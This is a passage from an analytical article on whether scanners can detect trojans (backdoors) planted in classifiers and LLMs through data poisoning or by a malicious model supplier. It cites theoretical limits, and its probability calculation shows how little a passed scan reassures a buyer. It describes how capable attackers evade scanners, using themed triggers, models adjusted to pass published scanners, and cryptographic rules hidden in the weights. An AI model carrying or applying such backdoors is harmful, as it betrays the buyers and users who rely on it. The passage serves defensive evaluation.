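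An attacker who only poisons web pages doesn't control a developer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that defenses such as spectral signatures could probably detect trojans planted through data poisoning. Kaneko's proof that attackers can't hide the rule behind a trigger using poisoned labels alone also supports this reply. But the proof doesn't cover poisoned examples that the attacker optimized with a secret key, and reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a trojan.

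In one set of Kaneko's experiments, examples labeled by an existing trigger inversion method adequately replaced the triggered examples that a buyer lacks, as long as the rule was only moderately complicated. More complicated rules required more examples.

The reply is weaker against a malicious supplier, who controls the weights and every random number used in training. TrojAI's scenario included such suppliers. The remaining obstacle is that the second proof doesn't cover the much more complicated networks used for LLMs. The question is therefore open, but the lack of a proof isn't evidence that a scanner would work. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that hides a cryptographic rule directly in a model's weights.

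Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept some risk of a trojan. Instead of scanning the model, a buyer could require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose alone. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only when the buyer specifies the algorithm, so it helps less when the buyer relies on the supplier's expertise.

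### What a passed scan tells a buyer

There is a good case for scanning LLMs despite these limits. An attacker needs little skill to make a trojan with a fixed trigger, such as the one that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-trigger trojans in its test without needing a collection of labeled models. If a public repository scanned every upload this way, it could catch careless attackers and force others to use methods that take more skill or more control over training.

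But these scores are weak evidence of how well the scanners would work against a capable attacker, who can adjust a trojaned model until it passes the published scanners, or choose a theme or situation as the trigger. The developers mostly tested their scanners on trojans not designed to evade them, and BAIT's drop from 91 to 32 percent shows how much that can matter.

Suppose that 1 percent of models contain a trojan with a fixed reply, and that clean models always pass BAIT's scan. If BAIT catches 91 percent of the trojans, a model that passes has a 0.09 percent chance of containing one. If every attacker has used the countermeasure, the chance is 0.7 percent, so passing the scan barely reassures the buyer. If no efficient test can find the trojans, the chance is still 1 percent.
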